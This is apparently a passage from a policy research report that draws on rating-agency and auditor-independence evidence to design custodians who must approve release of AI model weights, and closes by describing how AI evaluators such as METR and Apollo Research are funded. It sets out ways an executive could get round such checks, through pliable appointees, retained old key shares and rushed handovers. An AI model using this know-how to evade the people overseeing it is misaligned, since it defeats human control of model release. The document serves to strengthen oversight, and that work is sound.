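Two former Moody's employees described what happened to people who resisted. Richard Michalek, a lawyer who analysed CDOs, said several banks had asked Moody's to keep him off their deals and that a senior executive had warned him that difficult analysts would have to be replaced. Eric Kolchinsky ran the group that rated subprime CDOs. In September 2007 he learned that Moody's was about to downgrade many of the bonds inside the CDOs he was rating. He argued that using the old ratings would be securities fraud. When his manager did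 nothing, he went to a more senior manager, and Moody's changed its procedure. A month later, days after Moody's had downgraded $33bn of subprime bonds, his manager demanded to know why the group's market share had fallen from over 98% to 94%. Soon afterwards she moved him to a smaller job with lower pay.

The subcommittee picked its exhibits from hundreds of thousands of documents, and some of its witnesses had left their employers unhappily. Even the messages it selected show some resistance. In 2005, an S&P employee wrote that altering the criteria to win deals was a bad idea because it put the whole franchise at risk. Kolchinsky himself thought most Moody's analysts were honest and saw little outright fraud. In his account, managers relaxed their standards without planning to, because mortgages had been performing well and a change in method was easy to justify.

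### Ratings shopping

Published ratings can be too high on average even if every agency is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models agencies that are as likely to rate a security too low as too high. The issuer sees several ratings and publishes the best one. Investors who do not allow for this selection then pay too much.

The size of the bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. If their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the higher of two ratings is too high by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ, and the highest of three by about 0.85σ. A notch is one step on the full rating scale, such as from A to A+. The table applies these results to a simple bond, with a typical error of half a notch, and to a complex security, with a typical error of two notches.

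| Agencies consulted | Average inflation, simple bond | Average inflation, complex security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 notches | 0 notches |
| 2 | 0.28 notches | 1.13 notches |
| 3 | 0.42 notches | 1.69 notches |

Skreta and Veldkamp used this reasoning to explain why issuer-pays could work tolerably for decades and then fail. Agencies rarely disagree much about an ordinary corporate bond, so an issuer gains little by shopping around for a better rating. When securities become harder to assess, the agencies' ratings differ more, and the issuer has more to gain from shopping around.

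An AI company could shop for custodians in the same way. It could interview ten candidates who differ over how strictly to read "written board approval" and hire the five who read it most loosely, without any candidate having softened a view to get the work.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds agencies that are willing to lie. In its model, an agency inflates a rating when the fee it would otherwise lose exceeds the expected damage to its reputation, which is close to the refusal condition for custodians. Inflating ratings is most profitable when many investors take them at face value and when defaults are rare enough that a false rating will probably go unnoticed. Both conditions are more likely in a boom. Competition can make the problem worse, because issuers can take their business to another agency. As a remedy, the paper proposes that issuers pay before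 they know the result and that agencies publish every rating.

Studies of real bonds support the idea that issuers shop for ratings, though they disagree about CDOs. In the corporate market, *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* estimates each agency's usual bias towards a given company and finds that new bonds more often carry ratings from the agencies biased in the company's favour. The pattern is strongest for bonds with a single rating, and issuers often delay a less favourable rating until they have sold the bond. Investors seem to account for some of this bias, because they demand higher yields on bonds with inflated ratings.

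Ichimura (2009), in *Benmelech and Dlugosz The Credit Rating Crisis*, reports Benmelech and Dlugosz's finding that, among CDOs built from mortgage and similar securities, tranches with only one rating, particularly from S&P, were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008 and had larger downgrades. This fits rating shopping, in which banks take advantage of differences between agencies, because a bank that has found one generous agency has no reason to ask another. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with one rating. They argue that the agencies catered to the banks by making upward adjustments when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. If catering was common, a second rating paid for by the same bank gave investors little protection.

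### Measuring the effects of payment and competition

Moody's and S&P, the two main agencies, began charging issuers at different times in the 1970s, which gave researchers a natural experiment. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared their ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them in July 1974, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the change, because Moody's ratings served as the benchmark.

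S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this rise cut a bond's yield by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that probably brought in higher fees or that came from weaker borrowers.

Higher ratings might also be more accurate if companies tell more to an agency they have hired. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and finds that optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later. After the switch, these agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies that investors paid. Both accounts may be partly right. Inside information would matter more for weak borrowers, but it does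 not as easily explain higher ratings on bonds with high fees. An AI company might likewise be more open with an auditor it had chosen, so taking the choice away could reduce the auditor's access.

A second test compares the ratings an agency approved with those its model supported. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) does this for 916 CDOs rated by a top agency. The agency frequently approved a larger AAA tranche than its main model implied, and it made the largest adjustments where the model supported the smallest AAA tranches. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the CDOs with AAA ratings met only the agency's default standard for AA. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Analysts can have good reasons to depart from a model, but if they had them here, those CDOs should have held up about as well as the others.

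Fitch's growth into a serious third competitor let researchers test the theory that competition can make ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared ratings across industries and over time as Fitch's market share varied. Where Fitch gained ground, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted default less well. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute that competition was the cause. They found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings once they accounted for lasting differences between industries.

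Competition from an agency that investors paid, the Egan-Jones Rating Company, seems to have had the opposite effect. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones began covering them, and found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk. Stock and bond markets also reacted more strongly to S&P's rating changes, according to CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014). Issuers still paid S&P throughout, so competition from Egan-Jones appears to have improved S&P's ratings without any change to how S&P was paid. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have chosen those that investors were already watching closely.

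Having investors pay for ratings does not guarantee quality. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that S&P's corporate ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, which investors pay, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors who face limits on risky holdings also have a reason to want generous ratings, which let them earn more without breaking the rules.

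### Models, regulation and complexity

The main alternative explanation for the failures of 2007 is that the rating agencies used bad models. Barnett-Hart (2009), in *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown*, studied 735 CDOs and traced their poor performance mainly to low-quality mortgages from 2006 and 2007. She concluded that the agencies made mistakes because they relied too heavily on models with poor inputs.

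A small error in estimating how likely mortgage tranches are to default together could make a CDO's rating badly wrong. Suppose a CDO holds 100 mortgage tranches, each with a 10% chance of default, and its AAA tranche loses money only if more than 20 of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 0.08%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a nationwide housing slump in which each tranche is 60% likely to default, but each tranche's overall chance of default is still 10%. The AAA tranche then loses money about 5% of the time, roughly sixty times as often. A group of custodians can fail in the same way if a single cause affects many of them at once.

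The banks' own losses also suggest that the rating errors were honest. By October 2008 Citigroup had written down $34.1bn on CDOs of this type and Merrill Lynch $26.1bn. The banks would hardly have risked such losses if everyone in charge had known that the ratings were false. That argument is weaker for individual bankers, who received their bonuses long before the losses. Michalek recalled one who answered a question about a deal's terms with "IBG-YBG", short for "I'll be gone, you'll be gone".

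But the quality of the models also depended partly on money. Raiter testified that his group collected data on about 2.8 million loans for a new model, and that by early 2004 a preliminary analysis suggested the existing model underestimated the risk of some subprime and Alt-A loans. He said S&P delayed the new model for lack of staff and computing resources. In July 2006 S&P adopted a revised model that required 40% more protection for subprime securities to be rated BBB, but it did not apply the model to securities it had already rated. Retesting them would have led to downgrades and angered clients without bringing in new fees.

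Regulation created demand for high ratings regardless of who paid for them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded in its 2011 final report that rules requiring banks, insurers and pension funds to hold highly rated assets had put pressure on agencies to inflate ratings. It also found that the law barred the SEC from overseeing the substance of the agencies' models. American courts had also often treated ratings as opinions with strong free-speech protection, so agencies faced little legal risk if their ratings were wrong.

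Issuer-pays alone cannot explain when rating standards collapsed, because the agencies had already been charging issuers for about thirty years. In the late 1990s, S&P refused for several years to rate mortgage securities from Prudential because their structure failed its criteria. Arturo Cifuentes, who worked at Moody's from 1996 to 1999, said his group turned down deals that made no sense and used cautious assumptions where data were scarce. By 2006, mortgage securities had become harder to assess and far more profitable. Research by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, summarised by the Review of Finance, found that agencies gave their most optimistic ratings to the types of debt that earned them the most revenue.

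No study has measured what share of the 2007 failures came from issuer-pays. For ordinary corporate bonds in the 1970s, its effect on ratings was about a fifth of a category, while a fall from AAA to junk covers at least four letter grades. Issuer payment probably had a modest effect by itself and a much larger one when a few clients controlled huge revenues, could see a rating before buying it, and bought ratings that almost nobody else could check. Several of those conditions would also hold for an AI company's custodians.

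### Reforms after the crisis

The first reform targeted fees that depended on a deal closing. In June 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the three agencies under which banks had to pay for an agency's review of a mortgage security even if they did not hire it for the final rating. The SEC later barred agencies from rating securities they had helped design, barred analysts from fee negotiations, and required arrangers to share their data with other agencies, which could then publish ratings without being hired.

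The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an SEC office to inspect the agencies every year, made them easier to sue and required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. It left issuers free to choose and pay their agencies. The Senate had approved a plan for a board to assign rating work to agencies, but Congress replaced it with a study. The European Union went slightly further in 2013 by requiring issuers of some repackaged securities to change agencies every four years.

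One part of the American law exposed rating agencies to the same liability as other experts whose opinions appear in the documents that issuers file when selling securities. In July 2010 the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings, which the SEC's own rules required for publicly sold asset-backed securities. New sales stalled, and within days the SEC waived the requirement, which let the agencies avoid the liability. When everybody needs the same few firms, those firms can defeat a penalty by refusing to work. AI companies might be in a similar position if only a few organisations could act as custodians.

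The threat of penalties made agencies more cautious about corporate bonds. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that ratings were lower after the law, but also that false warnings were more common and downgrades were less informative to investors. The agencies seem to have protected themselves instead of becoming more accurate. A custodian facing a large fine for wrongful approval might similarly refuse proper requests.

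S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375bn to settle government claims over its pre-crisis ratings, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864m. By then, eight to ten years after the ratings, many of the managers responsible had left.

Competition for business also returned. In 2011 S&P withdrew its preliminary ratings of a commercial property deal at the last moment, and banks largely stopped hiring it to rate such deals. Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, found that S&P then gave more generous ratings than its competitors and won back some of the market. In 2015 the SEC fined S&P over some of these ratings and barred it from part of the business for a year.

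### Private ratings held by insurers

American life insurers now hold many loans with private ratings. A borrower or fund manager commissions the rating, and the agency shows it only to the investors concerned. Dodd-Frank told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings, but states regulate insurance, and they still let an insurer hold less capital against an asset with a higher rating. The insurer therefore benefits from a generous rating as much as the borrower does.

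The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, compared 109 private ratings with its own staff's assessments and found that the agencies' ratings were about 2.7 notches higher on average, with a wider gap for smaller agencies. The sample was small, and the association took the report off its website in 2025, saying the analysis needed clarifying. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned in October 2025 that smaller agencies had commercial reasons to inflate their ratings of private loans. Since January 2026, the association's staff have been able to challenge a rating that is at least three notches from their own.

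The association's figures show that two assessors disagree, and defaults have not yet shown which is right. But outside investors and rival agencies cannot compare a secret rating with their own view, so private ratings lack one of the protections that public ratings have. An AI company's contracts with custodians would probably be at least as private.

### Where the comparison with AI custody weakens

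Custody differs from credit rating in ways that affect both the risk and the remedy, though critics of plans for private AI verifiers cite rating agencies as a warning. A rating is a forecast, so two honest analysts can disagree by several notches, while a custodian mainly checks for the board's written approval. An arranger could also complete many deals with one lenient agency, but the chief executive in the example needs three of the five custodians.

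Other differences make custody harder to protect than ratings. Investors could limit the damage from one bad rating by spreading their money across many securities, but nobody can reduce the risk from a dangerous model's release that way. Investors who distrusted a rating could also demand a higher yield, whereas no market price shows when a custodian has become too lenient.

The evidence on issuer-pays exists because researchers could compare thousands of ratings with later defaults and see whether the ratings were too high on average. A custodian might face two improper requests in its career. One that would wrongly approve 20% of such requests has a 64% chance of refusing both, and one that would wrongly approve 5% has a 90% chance, so a clean record would be weak evidence of which kind the company had hired. If an approved copy stayed hidden, the wrongful approval might never enter the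 record.

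## Auditor independence rules and mandatory rotation

Companies also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have kept that arrangement through several scandals but limited the powers it gives companies. They differ most on renewal. The EU requires listed companies to change audit firms after a set number of years, known as mandatory rotation, while American companies can keep the same firm indefinitely. Rotation might also work for custodians, since it limits how much future income they could lose by refusing a company's request.

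### From Enron to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Most of the American rules date from the collapse of the energy company Enron in December 2001. Enron had hidden large debts in separate partnerships while Arthur Andersen, its auditor for 16 years, was reviewing its accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25m for the audit and $27m for other work, so Andersen risked losing more than twice its audit fee if it objected to the accounts. Several of Enron's senior accountants had also worked at Andersen.

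The Sarbanes-Oxley Act (*Public Law 107–204*, 2002) and more detailed SEC rules govern auditor independence in the United States. The main European law is EU Regulation 537/2014, which has applied to listed companies, banks and insurers since June 2016.

| The company's power | Limits in the United States | Limits in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Select the auditor | Independent directors appoint it | Independent directors shortlist at least two firms, and shareholders vote |
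| Set the fee | Independent directors set it, and it cannot depend on the result | It cannot depend on the result, and caps apply to other work |
| Renew the contract | No limit for the firm, five years for the lead partner | Ten years for the firm, with extensions, and seven for the partner |
| Dismiss the auditor | Allowed, but the company must announce it | Allowed only on proper grounds |

### Choosing and paying the auditor

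The independent directors sit on an audit committee. Sarbanes-Oxley forbids them to take any fee from the company beyond their pay as directors, and it requires them to settle disagreements between the executives and the auditor. The company must pay the auditor whatever fee the committee sets. A similar rule for custody would stop the chief executive in the example from threatening the custodians' contracts on her own authority. She would have to persuade the same directors whose written approval she lacks. But directors are still part of the company, and a committee that wants the same thing as the chief executive offers no protection.

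The EU rules are also meant to widen the choice of auditor. A company may not exclude smaller audit firms from bidding, and any contract clause that limits it to certain firms, such as a loan term requiring a Big Four auditor, is void.

Both systems ban contingent fees, which depend on what the auditor finds or whether a deal goes through. Rating agencies' fees often worked this way before 2008. The SEC also bars an audit firm and the people who work on an audit from owning shares in the client. A custodian with shares in an AI company would have a similar conflict, because refusing a request might delay a profitable launch.

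An auditor that does other work for a client has more income to lose. Sarbanes-Oxley therefore bans auditors from selling bookkeeping, valuations, legal services and several other kinds of work to the companies they audit. Some of these bans also stop auditors from checking their own work. The client's audit committee must approve any other services in advance. The EU bans a longer list of services and caps fees for most of the rest at 70% of the average audit fee over the previous three years.

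A second European test of dependence applies when one client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for three years in a row. The firm must then discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. If the share stays that high, the committee can let the firm continue for no more than two years. A specialised custodian of model weights would probably fail this test, since it would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15% of its fees, even if they all paid the same amount.

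Individual auditors may also hope to work for the companies they audit. Sarbanes-Oxley bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or top finance staff worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year.

### Dismissal and its publicity

An EU directive allows companies to dismiss an auditor only on proper grounds, and a disagreement over accounting or audit methods does not count. The national regulator must also receive an explanation when an auditor leaves partway through its term.

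An American company can dismiss its auditor at any time, but it must announce the change within four business days. It must disclose whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor left, and describe any serious disagreements during the last two years. The departing auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with that account, and the company must publish the letter. The company must also disclose whether it consulted the new auditor about a disputed item before hiring it, which makes shopping for a favourable opinion riskier.

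These rules lower d, the chance in the refusal condition that the outsider loses its contract for refusing. Publicity only works if somebody reacts to it, and when a company sells shares, its investors may. An AI company could adopt a similar rule for custodians without a change in the law. If the chief executive dismissed three custodians for refusing her request, she would have to publish a letter from each, though the custodians would need to leave out security details.

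Sarbanes-Oxley also forbids executives from coercing or misleading an auditor, and the SEC's examples include threatening to cancel the audit contract. An AI company comes close to making such a threat if it reminds a custodian during a dispute that the custodian's contract is due for review.

A company can avoid many of these protections by waiting for the auditor's contract to expire. In the EU the first contract can be as short as one year, and a company that then hires a different auditor does not have to justify the change as it would a dismissal.

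### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The recent American changes mostly affect supervision. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms and punish bad work, which raises both the chance of discovering a failure and the penalty for it. The board's chair resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chair. According to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, the SEC has since removed four of the board's five members and cut the PCAOB's budget by nearly 10%. The law firm expects gentler inspections and fewer enforcement actions.

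In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from having an auditor test their safeguards against accounting errors and fraud. Bloomberg Law reports in *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) that most listed companies would be exempt, though they would still have to report on their own safeguards. However, an amended standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work takes effect on 15 December 2026, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

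The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, is also reviewing the independence rules, but he denies that the aim is to weaken them (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). He has suggested that the PCAOB does not need its own independence rules. Audit firms must currently follow the SEC's or the PCAOB's rules, whichever are stricter. Any proposal to change the SEC's rules will come in 2027 at the earliest, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026).

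One of Hohl's reasons is that strict rules can leave a company with nobody to hire. An audit committee had told him that it had no choice of auditor, because only the largest firms can audit a big multinational and the rules excluded the other large firms. If one of the four biggest firms is the current auditor and two more do banned consulting work for the company, only one could replace it. Mandatory rotation makes this worse by excluding the current auditor as well.

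The UK kept the ten-year limit on audit firms after it left the EU, as set out in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Duration of the audit engagement*.

### The argument over rotation

Rotation can apply to the audit firm or only to the partner in charge. A new partner from the same firm may notice what the old one missed, but the firm still wants to keep the client. Changing firms also ends the old firm's income from auditing that client.

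Suppose an audit firm earns $1.5m a year in profit from one client, the same as the custodian in the earlier example. With no limit on the relationship and a discount rate of 8%, its income at stake is 1.5 / 0.08, or about $18.8m. A strict ten-year limit reduces this to $10.1m at the start, $6.0m after five years, $1.4m with one year left, and zero at the end.

EU member states may extend the ten-year limit to 20 years if the company invites other firms to bid after the first ten, or to 24 years if two firms audit it jointly. An auditor that expects to win that bidding has another $10.1m at stake in the tenth year, when a strict limit would have left it with nothing to lose. Germany withdrew these extensions in 2021, after the payments company Wirecard collapsed with €1.9bn missing from its accounts.

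Supporters of rotation also expect auditors to work more carefully if they know a rival will soon read their files. The EU requires the outgoing firm to share its earlier reports with its successor. The outgoing firm cannot audit the company again for four years. CEAOB, the committee of European audit supervisors, has advised that a shorter break does not restart the ten-year count.

Opponents of mandatory rotation reply that a new auditor knows less about the company and is easier to mislead. Companies pay for the bidding and for the staff time spent teaching the new auditor. An auditor that must leave soon has less reason to learn about the company. Where a country limits the tenure of both firms and partners, some partners get very little time. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2025) studies this problem. Under Italy's old limits of nine years for a firm and six for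 a partner, a partner who took over in the firm's seventh year had only three years left.

### What happened in Italy

Much of the evidence on mandatory rotation comes from Italy, which has required listed companies to change audit firms at least every nine years since 1975. Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they usually examine how much of a company's reported profit comes from accounting estimates that its sales and cash flows do not explain. When these unexplained amounts are large, the auditor has probably given executives more freedom to adjust profit.

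Mandatory rotation was expensive in Italy. Cameran, Francis and colleagues found in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* that new auditors charged 16% less than expected, although they worked 17% more hours in the first year, so they earned about 28% less per hour. Later fee increases more than made up for the discount. This looks like the low-balling that DeAngelo described, which Barua and colleagues could not find in the United States. Audited profits were also of lower quality in a new auditor's first three years than afterwards, which fits the argument about lost knowledge.

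Until 2006, Italian companies hired an audit firm for three years and could renew the contract twice. An auditor had a reason to please the client in its first two terms to win renewal, but it had to leave after the third regardless. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2013) found that auditors were stricter in the third term than in the first two.

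The Italian results are the closest available evidence on how a custodian would behave with no prospect of renewal, but there are two other possible explanations for them. An auditor knows the company better in its seventh year than in its first, and it may be preparing for its successor's criticism. A sudden improvement between the second and third terms would suggest that the auditor was responding to the lack of another renewal or to its successor's expected criticism, while an improvement after the first term would suggest learning. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, conclude that the Italian results cannot separate the effect of learning from the effect of approaching rotation.

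In 2006 Italy replaced the three renewable terms with a single term of nine years, and began requiring a new audit partner after six years. Horton and colleagues used the change to compare partner rotation with firm rotation, studying 1,100 annual accounts from 227 companies between 2006 and 2012. The partner had to change in 150 cases, and in 76 of those the audit firm changed too.

Changing the audit partner reduced the unexplained part of profits by 26% to 36%, depending on the measure. Changing the firm as well did not reduce it further. Share prices followed reported profits more closely after a change of partner, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. They followed profits less closely after a change of firm. When Horton and colleagues compared only the year of the change with the year before, the improvement in the accounts remained but the difference in investors'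 reactions disappeared.

A new partner has no earlier decisions to defend, which could interrupt the gradual drift that Moore and colleagues described. This would explain an improvement without any change in the firm's income, though the Italian study did not test the explanation.

The study does not prove that rotating firms is useless. Horton and colleagues point out that partners may behave well because another firm will eventually inspect their work. Their comparison would also miss the benefit if a nine-year limit made auditors slightly stricter every year, because the accounts need not improve in the year the firm changes. Measuring that effect would require similar companies with no limit, but every listed company in Italy had one.

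### Evidence from other countries

South Korea required companies to rotate audit firms from 2006 to 2010, and studies disagree on whether audit quality improved. According to the review by Horton and colleagues, Kwon, Lim and Simnett examined audit hours, fees and quality. Their findings on costs were similar to those of the Italian research, and they found no clear gain in quality. Kim and Yi found that quality improved after the rule took effect. Spain had a rotation rule from 1989 to 1995, and a study of its auditors found no significant change in their incentive to issue biased reports.

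Research on partner rotation is no more consistent. Two Chinese studies found better audits around the time of a forced change of partner, and a third found that auditors were more likely to qualify their approval of the accounts. A study in Taiwan found no improvement. In both countries, two partners share responsibility for each audit, so these results may not apply where one partner is in charge.

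In the United States, where audit partners must change after five years, Gipper, Hail and Leuz found little benefit from a new partner. They also found that the outgoing partner worked fewer hours in the last two years than in the first three, which supports the worry that audits weaken in a partner's final years. Another American study found that companies corrected past accounts more often after a new partner arrived. New partners may be finding old errors even if their own audits are no better.

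The EU's rule has had little time to produce clear results. Companies whose auditors had served for more than 20 years in 2014 had until 2020 to replace them, and those whose auditors had served 11 to 20 years had until 2023. Many of the first forced changes therefore coincided with the pandemic, which disrupted both audits and profits. Before the rule took effect, Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio (2015) concluded in *The audit mandatory rotation rule* that research had not shown the benefits to outweigh the costs. An institute run by EY, one of the four firms that would lose clients under the rule, published that review, but independent journals had published similar findings.

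### Why the United States dropped firm rotation

Congress considered requiring companies to change audit firms periodically in 2002 but only ordered a study of the idea. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported the next year that mandatory rotation might not be the most efficient way to make auditors independent, and recommended waiting to see how well the other reforms worked.

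The PCAOB revived the idea of mandatory rotation in 2011. Companies and audit firms sent hundreds of letters, most of them opposing it because of the cost and the risk of mistakes by new auditors. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to bar the PCAOB from requiring rotation. The Senate never passed the bill, but the PCAOB abandoned its plan in early 2014. Horton and colleagues attribute the decision to political pressure.

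Negotiations also weakened the EU's version, raising the proposed limit from six years to ten, with extensions. In both places, the companies and audit firms that the rule would bind strongly influenced it. The Italian comparison of partners and firms came six years after the American decision and gives it some support.

### What changes when a custodian leaves

Like an auditor, a departing custodian has files to hand over, but also knows or holds part of a key. Keys are usually split by making each share a point on a secret curve. If three of five shares are needed, any three points are enough to work out the curve, which reveals the key.

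If the company replaces one custodian each year and gives each newcomer another point on the same curve, then after three years, three former custodians could combine their old shares and unlock the model without approval from any current custodian. To prevent this, at least three current custodians can together hide the same key in a new curve and issue five new shares. An old share cannot be combined with new ones, but three old shares from the same curve still work if their holders kept them.

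Everyone must therefore destroy their old share at each handover, but someone who stored it as an ordinary file cannot prove that no copy exists. It is safer to re-encrypt the weights with a new key. The old shares can then decrypt only an old encrypted copy, if somebody kept one. Such a copy could be as easy to forget as the old permission that made the Ronin theft possible.

A custodian needs to know much less about the company than an auditor does. Someone who mainly checks for a board's written approval can learn the job in weeks, so the poor first years found in Italy should be a smaller problem. The handover itself is the greater danger, because the chief executive might report that a custodian has resigned, propose a friend as the replacement, and ask the others to issue new shares quickly. Issuing shares to the wrong person can be as harmful as approving a copy, so it needs at least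 as much checking.

A custodian organisation could rotate the person who decides on requests, as audit firms rotate partners, while keeping its key share in the same secure device. The new person would have no earlier approvals to defend and no friendships with the company's staff. The organisation could still lose its retainer, so rotation helps more with biased judgment than with fear of dismissal.

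### Renewable and fixed terms

The length of a custodian's contract matters less than what the company can do before the contract ends. The table gives L, the smallest loss from a discovered wrongful approval that would give the custodian a financial reason to refuse. As before, the custodian earns $1.5m a year, has a 60% chance of losing any income the contract does not guarantee if it refuses, and has a 10% chance of being discovered if it wrongfully approves.

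| Contract | At the start | End of year six | Start of year nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit, dismissal at any time | $113m | $113m | $113m |
| Nine-year limit, dismissal at any time | $56m | $23m | $8m |
| Three guaranteed three-year terms, renewable twice | $33m | $23m | $0 |
| One guaranteed nine-year term | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the only rule is a nine-year limit, the chief executive can still take away nine years of income from a new custodian. Three-year terms, which resemble Italy's old system, fully protect the custodian only in the third term. A single guaranteed term protects the custodian from the first day, but it would need a ban on other paid work for the company and a waiting period before the custodian's staff could take jobs there, like the one Sarbanes-Oxley requires for some auditors.

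A guaranteed term protects a careless custodian as well as a brave one, so the contract would need to allow removal for causes such as losing a key share or failing to answer requests. Someone other than the chief executive should decide whether such a cause exists. A custodian near the end of its term may also be less attentive, as the American partners apparently were.

A successor custodian could review the outgoing custodian's approvals, much as a new auditor reads the old auditor's files. If this review raised the chance of discovering a wrongful approval from 10% to 50%, the losses in the table would fall by four-fifths.

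### Staggered terms

If all five custodians' terms end together, whoever chooses their successors can replace the whole group at once. Staggered terms slow this down. With five-year terms and one vacancy a year, a chief executive who controls appointments must wait two to three years to fill a majority of three seats. With ten-year terms and a vacancy every two years, she must wait four to six. Shorter terms therefore have a drawback for custodians that they do not have for auditors, because more frequent vacancies give her more chances to appoint someone pliable.

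She may not need to wait for the third vacancy. Suppose an ordinary custodian approves an improper request 20% of the time, a pliable one does so 90% of the time, and all five decide independently. The chance of a wrongful release, which takes at least three approvals, is 5.8% with no pliable custodians, 16.5% with one, 41.4% with two (about seven times the chance with none) and 81.8% with three.

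Staggering also fails if somebody can remove custodians before their terms end. PCAOB board members served staggered terms, but the SEC still replaced four of the five. The SEC answers to Congress and the courts for how it uses such a power, whereas an AI company's chief executive might remove custodians under a private contract. She could also make the work so unpleasant that custodians resign. A resignation would bring her no closer to three approvals if the seat had to stay empty until somebody other than the leadership approved a successor. But the vacancy would leave only four shares in use, and losing two more would lock everybody out.

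## Who chooses and pays the auditors of AI companies

AI companies usually choose their own outside auditors, many of which call themselves evaluators, and settle the terms in private contracts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate that the non-profits and government institutes that test the safety of the most advanced models have only a few hundred full-time staff for this work. Some of these organisations accept fees from AI companies and others refuse them, but all need a company's cooperation to examine its unreleased models. Illinois has passed a law that makes audits compulsory from 2028, and a bill in Congress would do so nationally. Both let the developer choose and pay the auditor.

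### Fees, donations and free credits

METR, an American non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. Most of its income comes from foundations and individual donors, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71m in the six months to August 2026. Refusing fees has made hiring harder. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, says that checking a company's safety arguments takes people who know the latest research, and that METR has to compete with AI companies to hire them.

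METR still has some ties to the industry. It makes significant use of free credits for running the companies' models, both for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Donors can also have interests in AI companies. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round. This tie is weaker than a contract with Anthropic would be, because Anthropic cannot cancel the grants.

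Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, charges AI companies for its work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and says it generally asks for a market rate. It does not accept fees that depend on the outcome, or grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot work on its evaluation. These rules remove the most obvious reasons to favour a client during one job, but Apollo may still hope that the client will hire it to test the next model.

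Irregular, the security firm whose staff helped write *AI Security Priorities*, sells evaluations to AI developers. In September 2025 it announced $80m of investment led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia also owns shares in OpenAI, one of Irregular's clients.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes auditing and works on standards for it, but does not sell audits. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the non-profit in January 2026. Its donors include Fathom, which campaigns for licensed private verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI products. Unlike METR, AVERI has accepted donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but not from their executives.

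The UK AI Security Institute receives about £66m a year from the British government, so no AI company can cut its budget. But the government wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and in 2025 it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to demand access. Brundage and colleagues note that it publishes more about its methods and findings than other government testers. The institute also helps fund METR.

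### Dependence on access

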